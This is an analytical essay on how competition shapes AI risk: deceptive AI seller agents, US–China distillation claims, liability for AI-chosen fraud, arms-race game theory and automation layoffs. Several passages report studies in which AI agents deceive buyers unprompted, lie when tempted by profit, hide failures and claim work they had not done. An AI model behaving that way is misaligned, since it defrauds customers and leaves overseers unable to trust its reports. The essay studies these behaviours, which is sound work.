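*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) comes closer to separating rivalry from other pressure to make money. In the simulation, AI sellers faced higher platform fees, debt or a price war. When the market relied on sellers' reputations, dishonest sellers earned about 3% to 4% of the profit under every kind of pressure. Adding warrants, which are guarantees that make a false claim costly to the seller, reduced deception almost to zero among sellers facing fees or debt. In a price war, deception stayed about as high as with reputations alone.

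Competition rewards deception only when deception works. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that bid against one another deceived more than 84% of the time even when nobody had told them they could. When explicitly allowed to deceive, GPT-5 used more deception in its bids but didn't win more often. Buyers who can recognise lies would therefore remove some of the incentive to lie.

All these businesses were imaginary, and the models in Andon Labs' test knew it. An agent might behave better with real customers, or worse if it had more to gain.

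### A dispute between real competitors

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. Developers often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A company can also send millions of questions to a competitor's model and train its own model on the answers, copying skills that the competitor spent far more to develop.

In September 2026, a joint advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this on an industrial scale. It alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions, and companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks and hide who they were. The agencies argue that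 DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained this way.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, adds that the agencies provided no evidence.

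The two sides disagree more about how distillation has been used than about the technique itself. The agencies accept that it has legitimate uses but object to its scale and to the breaches of US companies' terms of use. The ministry's reply defends the practice more than it denies that Chinese firms have used it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) provides evidence from outside either government. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train domestic ones. It also notes that distillation is not illegal.

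Some details in the advisory look wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The motive here depends on competition. Chinese developers want to catch up despite restrictions on the chips they can buy, and a company with no rivals would have no other company's answers to copy. Penalties are a weak deterrent because the companies are abroad and can open new accounts. The agencies therefore suggest that US companies make distillation less useful by subtly altering their models' answers to suspected distillers. An honest customer mistaken for a distiller could then get worse answers without knowing it.

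Distillation may also affect the race between developers. If followers can copy a new skill quickly, a lead is worth less and, going by Gan's model, labs would then have less reason to hurry. But a leader might then keep its best models private, which would make it harder for outsiders to test them. Automated firms would probably have more disputes over such copying, since Patel expects data and intellectual property to be their main advantage.

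### Whether it is misuse when AI decides

An owner who tells an AI manager to defraud customers is misusing it. If the owner sincerely forbids fraud and the manager commits it anyway, the manager is misaligned with the owner. The case is harder to classify when the owner says only "maximise profit" and asks no questions.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a test that distinguishes lying under orders from lying when tempted. It first checks that the model knows the truth, for example that a customer is entitled to something. It then either instructs the model to deny this and make up a reason, or tells it only that the company would benefit if the customer went without. *DecepEval* (2026) divides temptation further, using theories of human fraud to sort more than 1,500 cases by whether they involve pressure, incentive, opportunity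 or conflict.

These tests can show whether a model lies without being told to, but not whether its owner objects. The owner's actions after finding out are better evidence of that. An owner who repays the customers and changes the system probably never wanted the fraud. One who keeps the money and changes nothing is misusing the AI from then on, even if the AI first lied without being told to.

Written instructions are poor evidence of what an owner wants. El and Zou told models to be truthful but rewarded persuasion in training, and the models followed the training instead of the instructions. A company could publish a strict honesty policy and use the same kind of training. But some owners won't know that their agents are deceptive. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 widely used agents on simple tasks with obstacles, such as reading or searching files. Hiding failures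 and claiming to have done work they hadn't were widespread among all of them.

If a developer trained a model to refuse to help with fraud, but the model obeys its owner's order to commit fraud, the owner is misusing the model and the model is also misaligned with its developer. When an AI pursues a goal of its own, such as gaining power, its owner's competition with other firms may have little effect on what it does.

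### Punishing a firm when no person decided

Many crimes require a guilty mind. For criminal fraud, prosecutors usually have to prove that someone meant to deceive. US courts can hold a company responsible for an employee's crime if the employee was doing their job and acted at least partly for the company's benefit. If an AI manager made the decision and no employee knew about it, there may be no person whose intent prosecutors can attribute to the company.

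Other laws don't require proof that the seller meant to deceive. El and Zou point to Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under Section 5, a false claim about a watch case can break the law regardless of who or what wrote it.

Automation also weakens deterrence by removing the threat of prison. Suppose a fraud would earn a firm $10 million but carries a 20% chance of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $6 million, so the firm would expect to profit. A human manager who also faced a 20% chance of prison might still refuse. If the manager would get a $500,000 bonus for the fraud but would pay $5 million to avoid prison, that risk is as bad for the manager as losing $1 million, twice the bonus. An AI manager that maximizes only the firm's expected profit would go ahead unless the fine were more than $50 million.

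Even a fine that large wouldn't deter a firm with only $40 million, because shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. An owner could also put each risky business in a separate company with few assets, which would be easy if AI could staff them all. To keep fines effective, governments could make such firms buy insurance or deposit money before they start trading. Governments could also ban a model that had committed fraud from managing any firm, which would affect every copy of it at once.

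Legislators have so far concentrated on compensating victims. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents companies sued over an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Victims still have to prove the rest of their case. The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers over defective systems as they can sue the makers of other products.

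In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault had led to harm by AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require proof of fault. Individuals can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost data, but a company whose secrets an AI agent had stolen couldn't, and neither could a customer who had lost only money.

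None of these measures creates a crime that fits a fraud chosen by AI. British law offers a possible model. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been criminally liable if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud for its benefit and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors still need a person who committed the fraud, but Parliament could extend the offence to AI agents. A court would then decide whether the company supervised its AI properly, without having to decide what the AI intended. Such a law would work whether or not the company had rivals.

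### Attackers who have no rivals

Someone can poison a water supply without competing in a market. The attack requires a motive, the means and some luck, and AI mostly affects the means. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judges that AI probably won't fundamentally change what attackers want but is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

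In November 2026 the UK's cyber agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers are using programs designed to test an organisation's defences with its permission. These programs direct AI agents to search a target's systems exhaustively and learn from each failed attempt. They cost little to run because attackers combine them with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or buy access to closed models from illegal resellers. One program, Artex, was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

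These attacks fall far short of mass harm. The agency says that they exploit familiar weaknesses, that they are easy to detect for now, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Killing thousands of people with a biological weapon would also require materials and laboratory work that a downloaded model can't supply. The report is good evidence that attackers can get capable AI cheaply, but it provides little evidence of how many could use it to cause a catastrophe.

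People who misuse AI can get it cheaply partly because suppliers compete. A company behind the leaders can attract users by charging less or by giving its model away, and it can't take back a model that people have downloaded. According to Chen and Li, the week to September 6 was the nineteenth in a row in which Chinese models were used more than American ones on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. They also report that nearly 200 US startups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Most of these users are presumably honest, but the models appeal to criminals for the same reasons they appeal to startups.

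The resellers connect the two kinds of misuse, because a company that wants to copy a model and a criminal who wants help with an attack both benefit from a middleman who hides their identity. If a company distils a closed model and releases the copy openly, people the original developer would have turned away also gain much of the original's capability.

### Whether fewer suppliers would help

Suppose there are k suppliers of a dangerous capability, and an attacker has a chance q of getting past each one's safeguards. If these chances are independent, the attacker gets access from at least one supplier with probability

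1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 20%, the attacker has a 20% chance with one supplier, 67% with five and 89% with ten. A trick that works on one model often works on others, so additional suppliers probably help the attacker less than this. But a single supplier that releases its model openly raises the chance to nearly 100%, no matter how careful the others are.

Concentration would therefore reduce access, especially if the remaining company kept its model closed. Stricter rules for all suppliers could reduce it by about as much. If regulation cut q from 20% to 4%, an attacker with five suppliers to try would have an 18% chance of access, slightly less than with one supplier at 20%. The five would still compete on price, but not by being less careful about whom they serve. The rules would have to cover suppliers in every country whose models attackers could use.

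Under a monopoly, attackers would still have every open model that people had already downloaded, and a thief who stole the monopolist's model would have the best one in the world. Defenders would lose cheap models for finding weaknesses in their own systems. Any protection from the monopoly would weaken as the technology became cheaper. If a capability costs $100 million to develop today and the cost halves every year, it will cost $1 million in less than seven years. The monopoly would then last only if something other than cost kept newcomers out.

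Automation could make attacks by individuals more dangerous even if competition between firms ended. A large attack has usually needed accomplices, and any of them might go to the police. If an attacker needs ten helpers and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that at least one does is 65%. AI agents could replace those helpers. A closed model might refuse, and its supplier might notice the attempt, but an attacker who has downloaded an open model can retrain it to comply and run it in private.

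## Arms races between states

Governments can do far more damage with AI than a lone attacker can, and they have a different reason for taking risks. Each may fear that a rival government will get powerful AI first and use it to dominate everyone else. The argument has four premises:

- at least two states are rivals;
- each fears falling behind;
- AI gives the leader a military or strategic advantage;
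- neither state can reliably check whether the other is holding back.

If all four are true, states may build AI faster and with fewer precautions than they would like, which makes accidents and war more likely.

Only the third premise has much to do with the economy, because a richer state can afford more weapons. None of the premises requires people to compete for jobs or companies to compete for customers. If one company ran the whole American economy and another ran the whole Chinese one, the two governments could still fear each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) attributes the rivalry to the lack of any authority above states. A government that can't count on outside help has to watch its relative power, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone. Economic growth can't give both countries more relative power. If both double their output, both are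 richer, but the balance of power between them is unchanged.

### Why a shared catastrophe might deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a global disaster may not make both states careful. The paper, which first appeared in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region*, analyses a pre-emption game, in which each player decides when to act and acting first brings a large advantage.

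The first state to deploy AGI is the leader, and the other is the follower. The AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It works as intended with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it fails, it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The follower gets a share S of the benefits. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

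The term (1 − π)D is in both lines because the catastrophe hits both states, whichever of them caused it. When a state compares leading with following, the two terms cancel. As long as S is below one half, the state prefers to lead whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D has dropped out, so a worse catastrophe doesn't make either state wait.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), I is 1, π is 0.8 and D is 10. Each state would rather lead than follow when V is above 1.25, but the leader expects to gain from deployment only when V is above 3.75. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If V is 3, the leader expects to lose 0.6 and the follower expects to lose 2. Each state would lose nothing if neither deployed, but would rather lead and lose 0.6 than follow and lose 2. Raising D to 100 leaves the bottom of the range at 1.25 and moves the top to 26.25, so states would deploy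 at an expected loss over a much wider range.

Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's game, in which a state that waits suffers the catastrophe anyway if its rival's AGI fails. A state that doesn't launch its missiles can expect to survive as long as its rival doesn't launch either, so the harm from a nuclear war is a reason against striking first but not against waiting.

Tan concludes that a warning accident, meaning a serious disaster short of extinction, wouldn't stop the race by itself. It might persuade both states that D is larger than they had thought, but D doesn't affect their choice. An accident could speed up the race if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of working and its rival's has a 75% chance, going first reduces the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, and the state deploys once V passes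 0.63 instead of 1.25. If an accident doubled its estimate of D to 20, it would deploy even an AGI worth almost nothing to stop its rival from going first.

But people also learn from accidents how likely failure is. If an accident cut both states' estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.4, the point at which they start to race would double from 1.25 to 2.5, because a state wins nothing if its AGI fails. So by Tan's own formula, some warnings would delay deployment, though states would still deploy at a loss over a wide range.

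A penalty that falls only on the state that deploys doesn't cancel out. Tan adds a liability that the leader pays if its AGI fails, and asks how large it must be for the leader to wait as long as a planner who counted both states' losses. In the example, the planner would wait until V reached 6.25, because the two states together lose 2D in a catastrophe. When the winner takes everything, a liability of 2D, or 20, makes the leader wait just as long. A liability of 10 would raise the threshold to 3.75, enough to stop states from deploying when their own expected losses from the AGI exceed its benefits.

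Nobody could collect the money after a global catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers deposit it in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Because that loss would be certain, the deposit could be smaller than the formula suggests. A certain loss of 4 would deter a state as much as a 20% chance of losing 20. Tan admits that nobody could post collateral on the scale of global ruin, but thinks smaller sums would still help. A more basic difficulty is that no authority could make the United States or China hand over a deposit, although a regulator can seize a company's.

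### Does the winner take everything?

Tan assumes that the first state to get AGI will dominate the other militarily, politically and economically, so the follower's payoff, S, is close to zero. The table shows how the same example changes when S is higher.

| Follower's share of the benefits | States race once V passes | The leader expects to gain once V passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
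| 20% | 2.08 | 4.69 |
| 40% | 6.25 | 6.25 |

Giving the follower a 20% share makes states wait longer but leaves the suicide region about as wide as before. The region closes only when the follower's share reaches 40%, or almost 49% if D were 100. So the winner doesn't have to take everything for the result to hold, but it does have to take clearly more than half.

A real winner might not get that much. In Sytsma's simulations for RAND, the follower sometimes catches up and sometimes falls far behind. A follower with working nuclear weapons could also refuse many of the leader's demands. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could remove that protection by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defences much better. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even superintelligence would struggle to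 overcome them.

Tan suggests raising S by treaty, with a "windfall clause" that obliges the winner to share its gains. But a dominant state might refuse to pay, as a dominant firm might.

### Whether the rival will deploy anyway

Tan's comparison between leading and following leaves out a third possibility, that neither state deploys. Suppose a state that waits thinks its rival will deploy with probability r. If the winner takes everything, deploying is better than waiting only if

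πV − I > (1 − r)(1 − π)D

With V at 3 and D at 10, the state deploys if r is above 30%. Raising D to 100 raises that threshold to 93%. The size of the catastrophe matters again when there is a real chance that the rival will hold back, and it has no effect only when r is 1.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, start before the race and let each country choose whether to join it. Two countries each pick a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still has a chance x of coming first, which is less than 50%. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. Each country accelerates whatever the other does if

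(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%. The left side is then 18. The table gives a country's expected payoff for two values of c.

| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 78 | 58 |
| It is cautious alone | 42 | 22 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 40 |

When c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both end up with 60 instead of 70. When c is 30, each country does better by being cautious if its rival is cautious and by accelerating if its rival accelerates, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A race therefore remains possible even though both countries would prefer to avoid it.

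The two models imply the same choice for a state whose rival is certain to race. In the RAND model, too, a country whose rival accelerates incurs c whatever it does, so c does not affect its choice. The models differ on whether the rival might realistically hold back. Tan's assumption fits the last weeks of a close race, when a state may have good reason to think its rival is about to deploy. It fits less well years earlier, when both could still stop.

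*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that mutual restraint is stable once the chance of catastrophic loss of control exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of a catastrophe. The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. The post cites Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Governments may weigh the outcomes differently, and a leader who thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction may see no benefit in stopping unless the rival has clearly stopped as well.

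*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly calls the situation a trust dilemma. It argues that anyone who favors racing because they believe superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to provoke war between great powers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, is more pessimistic. In its simplest game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike increases the instability, although shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

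The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, that states can't check each other's restraint. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose a pace repeatedly until AGI arrives. If AGI still seems far off, and two cautious countries earn more in the meantime than two accelerating ones, each can keep the other cautious by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because less time remains to carry it out. It also fails if neither country can detect that the other has accelerated.

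### War as well as accidents

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three dangers for a state that races. It could lose to its rival, it could start a war, or people could lose control of AI. Only the first two require a rival, but a race makes the third more likely by leaving less time for safety research and making it harder for the two countries to work on safety together.

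War could come through miscalculation. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they can only roughly measure what an AI system can do, and a secret cyberattack may already have disabled some of a country's defences. Both sides could therefore expect to win. Suppose two states are disputing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If one thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the other thinks it has a 60% chance, they expect to get 60 and 50 from war. These add up to 110, so no division of the 100 can give both what they expect from war. If they agreed that the chances were 70% and 30%, they would expect only 60 and 20, and many peaceful settlements would be better for both.

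A state might also attack to stop its rival from getting too far ahead. Rendall and colleagues are unsure how likely this is. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless research. Either might take the risk if the other's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for a crisis to begin.

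It isn't clear that both countries are racing. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that people associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of this story of a race. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But fear is enough for the second premise, because if American officials believe the story and speed up, China may decide it has to do the same.

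Some people want the United States to race because AI is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would let the country slow down at the critical moment to work on alignment. This would work only if China let the lead grow without attacking and the US government then chose to use it for safety, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that either would happen.

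### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will restrain each other by force if necessary. A state that tries to dominate the world with AI threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the system. They therefore expect the rivals to sabotage the project, first by secretly interfering with training and, if that fails, by physically attacking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation. To make the situation more stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

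In terms of Tan's game, sabotage works like a liability. It falls mainly on the state that races, so it doesn't cancel out.

Among the critics, Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state ends up with nothing whether it abandons its project or loses it to sabotage. If the prize is worth 100 and sabotage has an 80% chance of working, racing still brings an expected 20, minus what the state spends on trying. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that protecting a project against sabotage would itself be expensive and slow, and that rivals could escalate further. They also make the more modest and more believable claim that the threat would be useful even if it only pushed a determined state towards less dangerous methods.

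David Abecassis objects that AI might go from automating its own development to superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months or years. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could reliably identify who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this unimportant, since the aim is to stop a project, not to punish its owner. But a state that can't tell who attacked it might retaliate against the wrong country. Rehman and colleagues also worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk.

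Perhaps the biggest weakness of threatening to attack a rival's AI projects is that the most believable threats may be the least effective. A government could plausibly order a cyberattack on a rival's training run, but Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether one would be enough to stop it. Missiles would probably destroy a data centre, but a threat to fire them at a nuclear power is much harder to believe. Better algorithms may eventually allow states to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, without large data centres to attack.

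### The flash war

A disaster could also happen without anyone wanting to attack or race. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons. Each hopes to deter an attack by showing that it would detect one at once.

In one version of Critch's story, each country's system automatically retaliates with everything it has. One day a system malfunctions, reports an attack that isn't happening and starts a war that kills everyone. In the other version, people read the system's reports and have public orders to retaliate if it detects an attack. The system malfunctions, the people believe it, and the same war follows. Critch argues that both wars happen because each country deters threats by making threats of its own.

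People who oversee an automated launch system can still prevent a mistaken launch if they are free to doubt the machine. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of a serious false alarm each year. If it retaliates automatically, the chance of war within 30 years is 96%. If people catch 95% of the false alarms, the chance falls to 14%, but if their orders and lack of time let them catch only half, it is 79%. A rule that a person must approve every launch therefore achieves little unless that person has the time and authority to refuse.

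The scenario requires two armed states that distrust each other. It doesn't require economic competition or a race to build AGI, and the automated version doesn't require any human decision at the time.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have started to discuss these dangers. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of the need for some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed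 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement after the talks included this, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026).

In the same month, the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to get computing power. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Since November 19, advanced chips for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have required a US licence (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access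 to overseas chips.

This is weak evidence that states can agree to slow down. Neither government has publicly promised to develop AI more slowly or to admit inspectors. Even if both sides keep the pledge on military decisions, it would rule out only the automated version of Critch's story. The incident channel is probably the most useful result, because even while they race, both countries benefit from knowing that an accident wasn't an attack.

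The chip rule could make the race less dangerous or more dangerous. A larger American lead might give the United States time for more safety work, and the United States could offer to ease the rule in exchange for limits it can verify. But China could also take the rule as proof that the United States means to dominate it, which would strengthen the fear that drives the race.

### Rivalry without soldiers or workers

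If AI and robots did all paid work, states could still be rivals, since none of the four premises depends on people earning wages. Replacing human leaders with AI might change as little as replacing a firm's managers does. But an AI leader might make fewer mistakes in a crisis than people do. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that AI could help states monitor arms agreements and make binding promises. Automation could therefore weaken the premise about trust while the others remained true.

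Automation could also make governments more willing to start wars. Suppose a government expects to gain 50 from an invasion but lose 20 in equipment and 40 from soldiers' deaths and the public anger that follows. It doesn't invade. If robots do the fighting and the expected losses fall to 30, it does. Robots would also reduce the losses from defending a country, which might leave the invader with less to gain, and they wouldn't protect either country's cities from nuclear weapons. Critch imagines a slow version of such a war, in which each side reluctantly builds deadlier robots until nobody is left, although a slow war gives people more chances to make peace.

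When machines plan attacks and defences in seconds, a country that waits for human approval may lose, so each country has a reason to remove people from more decisions. Rendall and colleagues fear that this could extend to the decision to use nuclear weapons, especially in weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union automated part of that decision with its "dead hand" system.

Computing power would matter more to a nation's strength, and population less. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that AI turns capital into labour, so a nation's power may come to depend on how many advanced chips it has and how good its AI is. Suppose one country has 100 million workers and 20 million chips, and another has 500 million workers and 5 million chips. If each chip does the work of ten people, the second country has the larger workforce, equivalent to 550 million people against 300 million. If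 each chip does the work of 100 people, the first country has the larger workforce, equivalent to 2.1 billion people against 1 billion. Restrictions on chips would then limit the size of a rival's army and workforce as well as the quality of its AI models, and a chip factory could be worth fighting over, as oilfields have been. A government that relied on chips for its workforce and army might no longer need most of its people to win a war, though it would need its power stations and data centres.

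## Replacing workers and the loss of their bargaining power

Ordinary people would have much less bargaining power if governments could fight wars without most of them and firms could make goods without them. In the usual account of how this might happen, competition leads each firm to replace workers with AI to save money, even if all the firms would earn more by replacing fewer. Once AI does most jobs, people would no longer compete for work, and employers and governments would have less reason to care what they want. The account therefore attributes the danger first to economic competition between people and later to the end of that competition.

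### Why firms might replace too many workers

One reader of Patel's essay objected that Google would hurt itself by replacing its engineers. The objection suggests a possible limit on automation, since firms should stop laying off workers if they can see that layoffs are reducing their own sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why they might not stop.

In the model, N identical firms sell the same product. A person does each task for a wage w, and AI can do it for c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and the cost of fitting AI into the next task, kα, rises with the share α of tasks a firm has already automated.

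Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Those who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their lost wages through new jobs or public support. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms share the industry's sales equally, so a firm that lays off a worker loses only ℓ/N, and its rivals lose the rest. It keeps automating until the next task would cost as much to automate as it saves, which gives

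α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose together, they would count the whole loss and stop at α = (s − ℓ)/k. Neither share can go below 0 or above 1.

Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI costs $30, so automating a task saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their wages, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry $35 in sales. Split equally among seven firms, that loss is $5 each. If k is $100, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although their combined profit would be highest at 35%. These proportions come from an illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, not from data.

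The table shows how the daily profit of a firm with 1,000 tasks changes, compared with no automation anywhere.

| | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates 35% | +$6,125 | −$2,875 |
| The firm automates 65% | +$10,625 | +$1,625 |

Whatever the other firms do, each firm earns $4,500 more by automating 65% than by automating 35%. All seven therefore automate 65%, and each gains $1,625 instead of the $6,125 it would have gained if they had all stopped at 35%. Workers also do worse, because the income of each firm's original 1,000 workers falls from $100,000 a day to $54,500 rather than to $75,500.

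When more firms share a market, each bears less of the damage and so automates more. Two firms would automate 52.5% of their tasks, and a hundred would automate nearly 70%. For every 1,000 tasks, automation would raise daily profit by $6,125 for a monopolist, $4,594 for each of two firms and $122 for each of a hundred. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the problem to be worst in fragmented industries that use very capable AI, rather than among a few dominant technology companies.

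Firms can even make themselves poorer than they were before AI arrived. If AI costs $70 a day instead of $30, automating a task saves the firm $30 but reduces the industry's sales by $35. The seven firms would earn the most together if none of them automated. But each firm still bears only $5 of the loss from each task it automates, so each automates 25% of its tasks, and its profit falls by $4,375 a day.

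More productive AI widens the gap. If an AI system produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating more than they do. When they all do this, their market shares stay the same, but they have laid off more people.

### Why the firms can't simply agree to stop

If six of the seven firms agree to automate at the rate that is best for them as a group, they choose 40%, because together they bear six sevenths of the lost sales, or $30 a task. The seventh firm still automates 65%. It gains $9,125 a day while each member of the agreement gains $4,750, so each member has a reason to leave.

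Such an agreement would also be hard to police. A firm can't easily see how much of a rival's work AI does, whereas a seller can see a rival's price, as the AI agents in Andon Labs' vending machine cartels could. Retaliation would come late, because a firm that has sacked its staff and rebuilt its business around AI can't quickly go back. Antitrust law might also forbid the agreement.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating it imposes on the firm's rivals. In the example, a tax of $30 a day brings automation down to 35%. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would help people live but would leave automation at 65%, because a firm's share of that spending doesn't depend on how many workers it replaces. A tax on profits wouldn't change the rate either, since the choice that gives the highest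 profit before tax also gives the highest profit after it. Wage insurance for displaced workers would help by raising η.

Changing who gets the profits reduces automation surprisingly little. If firms gave workers all their profits and the workers spent half the money on the industry's products, automation would fall from 65% to 61%. The result would be the same if the owners kept the profits and spent half of them on those products. The effect is small because most of the spending still goes to rival firms.

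The theory of this trap is clearer than the evidence for it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and that its chief executive expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. But firms would lay people off to save money even without a trap. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be a better sign of one, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement hasn't yet reached the scale at which this would show.

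The model also measures losses in money, which probably makes them look larger than they are. In its basic version, the industry produces as much as before and sells it more cheaply, so people who still have an income can buy more. Other simplifications make the losses look smaller. For example, the model covers a single industry, and a monopolist there would still ignore the sales that its layoffs cost firms in other industries, which only a firm that ran the whole economy would fully count.

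### What is left of the trap when wages are gone

The trap depends on customers who live on wages. If the wage w is zero, ℓ is also zero, and a firm that has replaced all its workers has no one left to lay off. The argument therefore applies to the transition to automated labour and has little bearing on the world afterwards.

Competition may affect when firms reach full automation more than whether they do. In the example, a monopolist automates 35% of its tasks and seven rivals automate 65%, so competition accounts for less than half of the rivals' automation. If AI becomes easier to fit into a business, k falls. The seven rivals automate everything once k drops to $65, and the monopolist does so at $35, because it saves more on each task than it loses in sales. A monopolist would delay full automation longer only if AI saved it less than it lost, which becomes less likely as AI gets cheaper.

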